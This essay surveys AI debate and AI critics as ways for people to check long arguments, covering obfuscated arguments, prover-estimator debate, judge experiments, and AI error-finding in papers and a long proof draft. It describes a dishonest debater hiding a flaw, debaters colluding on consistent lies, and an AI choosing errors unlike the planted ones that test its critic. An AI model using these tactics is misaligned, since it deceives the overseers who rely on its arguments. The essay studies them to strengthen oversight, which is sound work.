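The judge may not even need to know the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow down to one inference. The debaters agree that forgetful functors are unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that a certain free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor. They dispute only whether it follows that the free functor is unique. Someone who has never heard of a functor can see that it does. Irving and colleagues expected this example to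 make readers uneasy, and they asked whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand. Even a judge who is good at this would learn almost nothing about why the theorem is true.

The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They showed that debaters with unlimited computing power could help a judge with very little settle a wide range of formal questions. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a liar can exploit an opponent's limits.

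### Arguments that are wrong somewhere

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates about physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this an *obfuscated argument*.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, illustrates the difficulty of checking a long argument one step at a time. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number X and none above X either. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which. If they guess which half to challenge each time the range is split, they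 will almost certainly end up at a range that contains no factor, and the judge will see a correct step.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge might spot this trick, but the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build a dishonest argument, the debater repeatedly chose a smaller claim that would probably be true if their answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if it was wrong. After enough of these claims, they either ended up defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer. An honest argument can look the same to the judge. One debater says it is sound, the other says it must contain a mistake somewhere, and every step that anyone checks turns out to be right.

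In the 300,000-step argument, guessing the faulty half 19 times in a row is no better than picking a step at random. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate only when the argument is small enough to search, or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. Long experience may make an expert rightly confident, even if the expert can't turn that experience into steps for a layperson to check.

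### Two ways to avoid obfuscation

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing. The debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, so they can't hide a flaw behind a summary. A coding agent, for example, would have to document how and why every part of its program works. The person judges very little of this text, but the method assumes that such an argument exists and is short enough for an AI to write.

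Two years later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a method that doesn't require the full text:

1. Alice splits her claim into a few smaller ones.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each of these is true.
3. Alice picks one where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. They then repeat the process with that claim.
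4. At the end, a person judges one small claim. Alice earns points if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and more points for a larger error. She can also earn some on the way by catching inconsistencies in Bob's estimates.

Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and nobody knows which. Bob no longer has to find the false one, because he can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't estimate the chances any better, so she gains almost nothing from the obfuscation.

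But Bob can use the same low estimates against a correct argument that needs all ten claims. Alice can therefore be sure of winning with a correct argument only if it is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims change the probability of the conclusion only slightly. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is.

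| Argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| Most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do | 4 |
| Most studies support a drug, and 50 out of 99 do | 50 |
| A proof that needs every one of its 300,000 steps | 300,000 |

A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority in the first row, but only one would have to be wrong in the second.

Mathematical proofs are therefore a very bad fit for this method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and debate only the fuzzier claims. Their guarantee also holds on average over many questions, not for each one. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

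*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that works for each question. Bob wins if he can show that Alice's argument is too fragile. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters. If Alice says that two thirds of the studies support her but most don't, Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking a study she has lied about.

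Suppose the argument has three levels like this, with 99 smaller claims under each claim, which makes 970,299 claims at the bottom. One debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would catch it 95% of the time. This is far less work than checking every claim, but like random sampling, it depends on a false conclusion requiring many false claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking people questions.

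### People as judges

Most theorems about debate treat the person's judgments as correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for people who make mistakes when carrying out a check, but anyone applying its results has to supply an upper limit on how often that happens.

In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, AI systems debated questions about a text that the judges couldn't see. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, against a baseline of 60%. Other judges heard from a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed with this adviser more often when it was a stronger model, and so became less accurate.

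Two later experiments measured people's accuracy before and after a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life.

| Topic | Before and after a debate | Before and after one-sided advice |
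|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Unfamiliar science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but an accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% that judges would get by guessing between two statements. The judges started below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Groups of judges who combined their answers by weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

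The comparison with one-sided advice may also overstate the benefit of debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that an adviser that must defend an assigned answer will sometimes have to argue for an answer it would never have given. It would be fairer to compare debate with an adviser that can choose its answer.

AI judges could save people's time, but Carro and colleagues got mixed results with them. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance.

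These experiments provide little evidence about very long arguments. In Carro and colleagues' debates, each side had three turns of at most 100 words, so a person can read a whole debate in less than three minutes. The judges didn't have to follow a dispute through 19 rounds or rule on a step whose terms they had never seen.

### AI critics and summarizers

An AI can also read the whole text and tell a person what it finds. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. It caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and gave fewer false alarms.

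Later models can do this with long technical documents. For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2026), an expert inserted inconsistencies by hand, and GPT-5, the best model tested, found 64% of them. It also reported 196 possible inconsistencies in 50 unaltered research papers. The researchers judged that 136 of these were real and that the papers' authors had missed them, which leaves 60 false alarms, or slightly more than one per paper.

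In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026), a mathematician describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself. One of these papers was his own, from 2023, and he had long had doubts about its last section.

This is a better record than the one for inconsistencies, but he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an even chance that a document contains one serious error. A critic that would find it 64% of the time reads the document and reports nothing. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that the error is there falls from 50% to

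0.5 × 0.36 ÷ (0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5) ≈ 26%.

A second critic would reduce this to about 11% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same errors, so the real figure would be higher.

A summary can leave out a problem, just as a critic can fail to report one. If every sentence in the summary has a page number, a reader can check what it includes, but would have to read the whole document to find out what it omits.

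### Masullo's 940 pages

The draft that Ravi Vakil posted on the day of Alpöge's release shows how fast AI readers have become. Alessandro Masullo had worked on his proof for 12 years, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). In *Hurried Announcement* (2026), Vakil writes that Brian Conrad had given extensive feedback and that the proof was "so far looking good." The plan had been for Masullo to polish the text at Stanford for a year before anyone announced it.

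About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. At 400 words a page, the draft has about 376,000 words and would take 26 hours to read without stopping, so nobody could have read it all by then. The update, as Torres quotes it, doesn't describe the problems.

Some of the reports could be false alarms, like the 60 about research papers. Probably not all of them are, since several people used different models, although models can share a misreading. A real problem might also be repairable. Appel's daughter found about 800 mistakes in the four-colour proof, and none of them invalidated it. Alpöge's code has already settled the conclusion, but people could still learn from Masullo's argument if it works.

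If a report points to an error in a particular lemma, Conrad and Masullo can read the lemma and decide whether the error is real without trusting any AI. If the models had found no errors, they would have had much less to go on, because nobody can confirm that result by reading one page.

### When is an error cheap to confirm?

The time it takes to confirm a reported error depends on what the report contains.

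| Report | How a person can confirm it |
|---|---|
| "The program crashes on this input" | Run the program |
| "This number isn't prime, because 641 divides it" | Do one division |
| "These two values are in the wrong order" | Compare the line with the standard |
| "This lemma misdescribes its objects" | Have a specialist rework the calculation |
| "This step needs a justification" | Try to supply one, perhaps for months |

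The first two reports include everything needed to confirm them, as did Heawood's objection to Kempe's proof. Heawood gave a map on which Kempe's method failed, and anyone with coloured pencils can work through it.

Other errors take longer to confirm because the reader first has to learn the subject. In The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's newspaper, an editor describes asking ChatGPT to find at least one error in each day's featured article. The editor often had to spend considerable time on the topic and its sources before confirming an error. Castillo-Ramirez avoided most of this work by choosing papers in his own fields.

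Even when each check is quick, many checks can take a lot of time. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has for decades paid $2.56 to the first reader who reports an error in certain of his books. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026) describes how he stopped examining new reports in November 2026 until he could publish updated lists of known errors, because readers with language models were sending reports faster than he could check them. Most of the recent reports he sampled repeated errors that other readers had already found. Software could remove many of the duplicates, but Knuth wants to check the accuracy of his books himself.

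### Where the trust goes

Delegating a check is most useful when the person ends up relying on something easier to check than the original text. With a proof assistant, the person can check a small kernel and a formal statement instead of millions of lines. An AI critic helps in the same way when it finds an error that a person can confirm. But when the critic approves a text, the person has only moved their trust from one AI to another, whose weights nobody can read.

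Relying on a critic can still be an improvement, because people can measure how often it misses errors. An auditor can plant 50 errors in documents similar to the ones being audited and count how many the critic reports. If the critic then finds no errors in a new document, that is stronger evidence that the document is sound if it caught 45 of the planted errors than if it caught 20. The test is less informative when the text comes from an AI that is trying to hide something, because that AI may choose errors unlike the planted ones.

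The critic also needs an incentive to report what it finds. Irving and colleagues worried that debaters who could both gain from appearing honest might agree on consistent lies, so the researchers insisted that one debater must lose when the other wins. A company that has one copy of a model review another copy's work should be at least as careful. It can plant errors in the work, reward the reviewer for finding them, and have a person read a few of the texts the reviewer approved.
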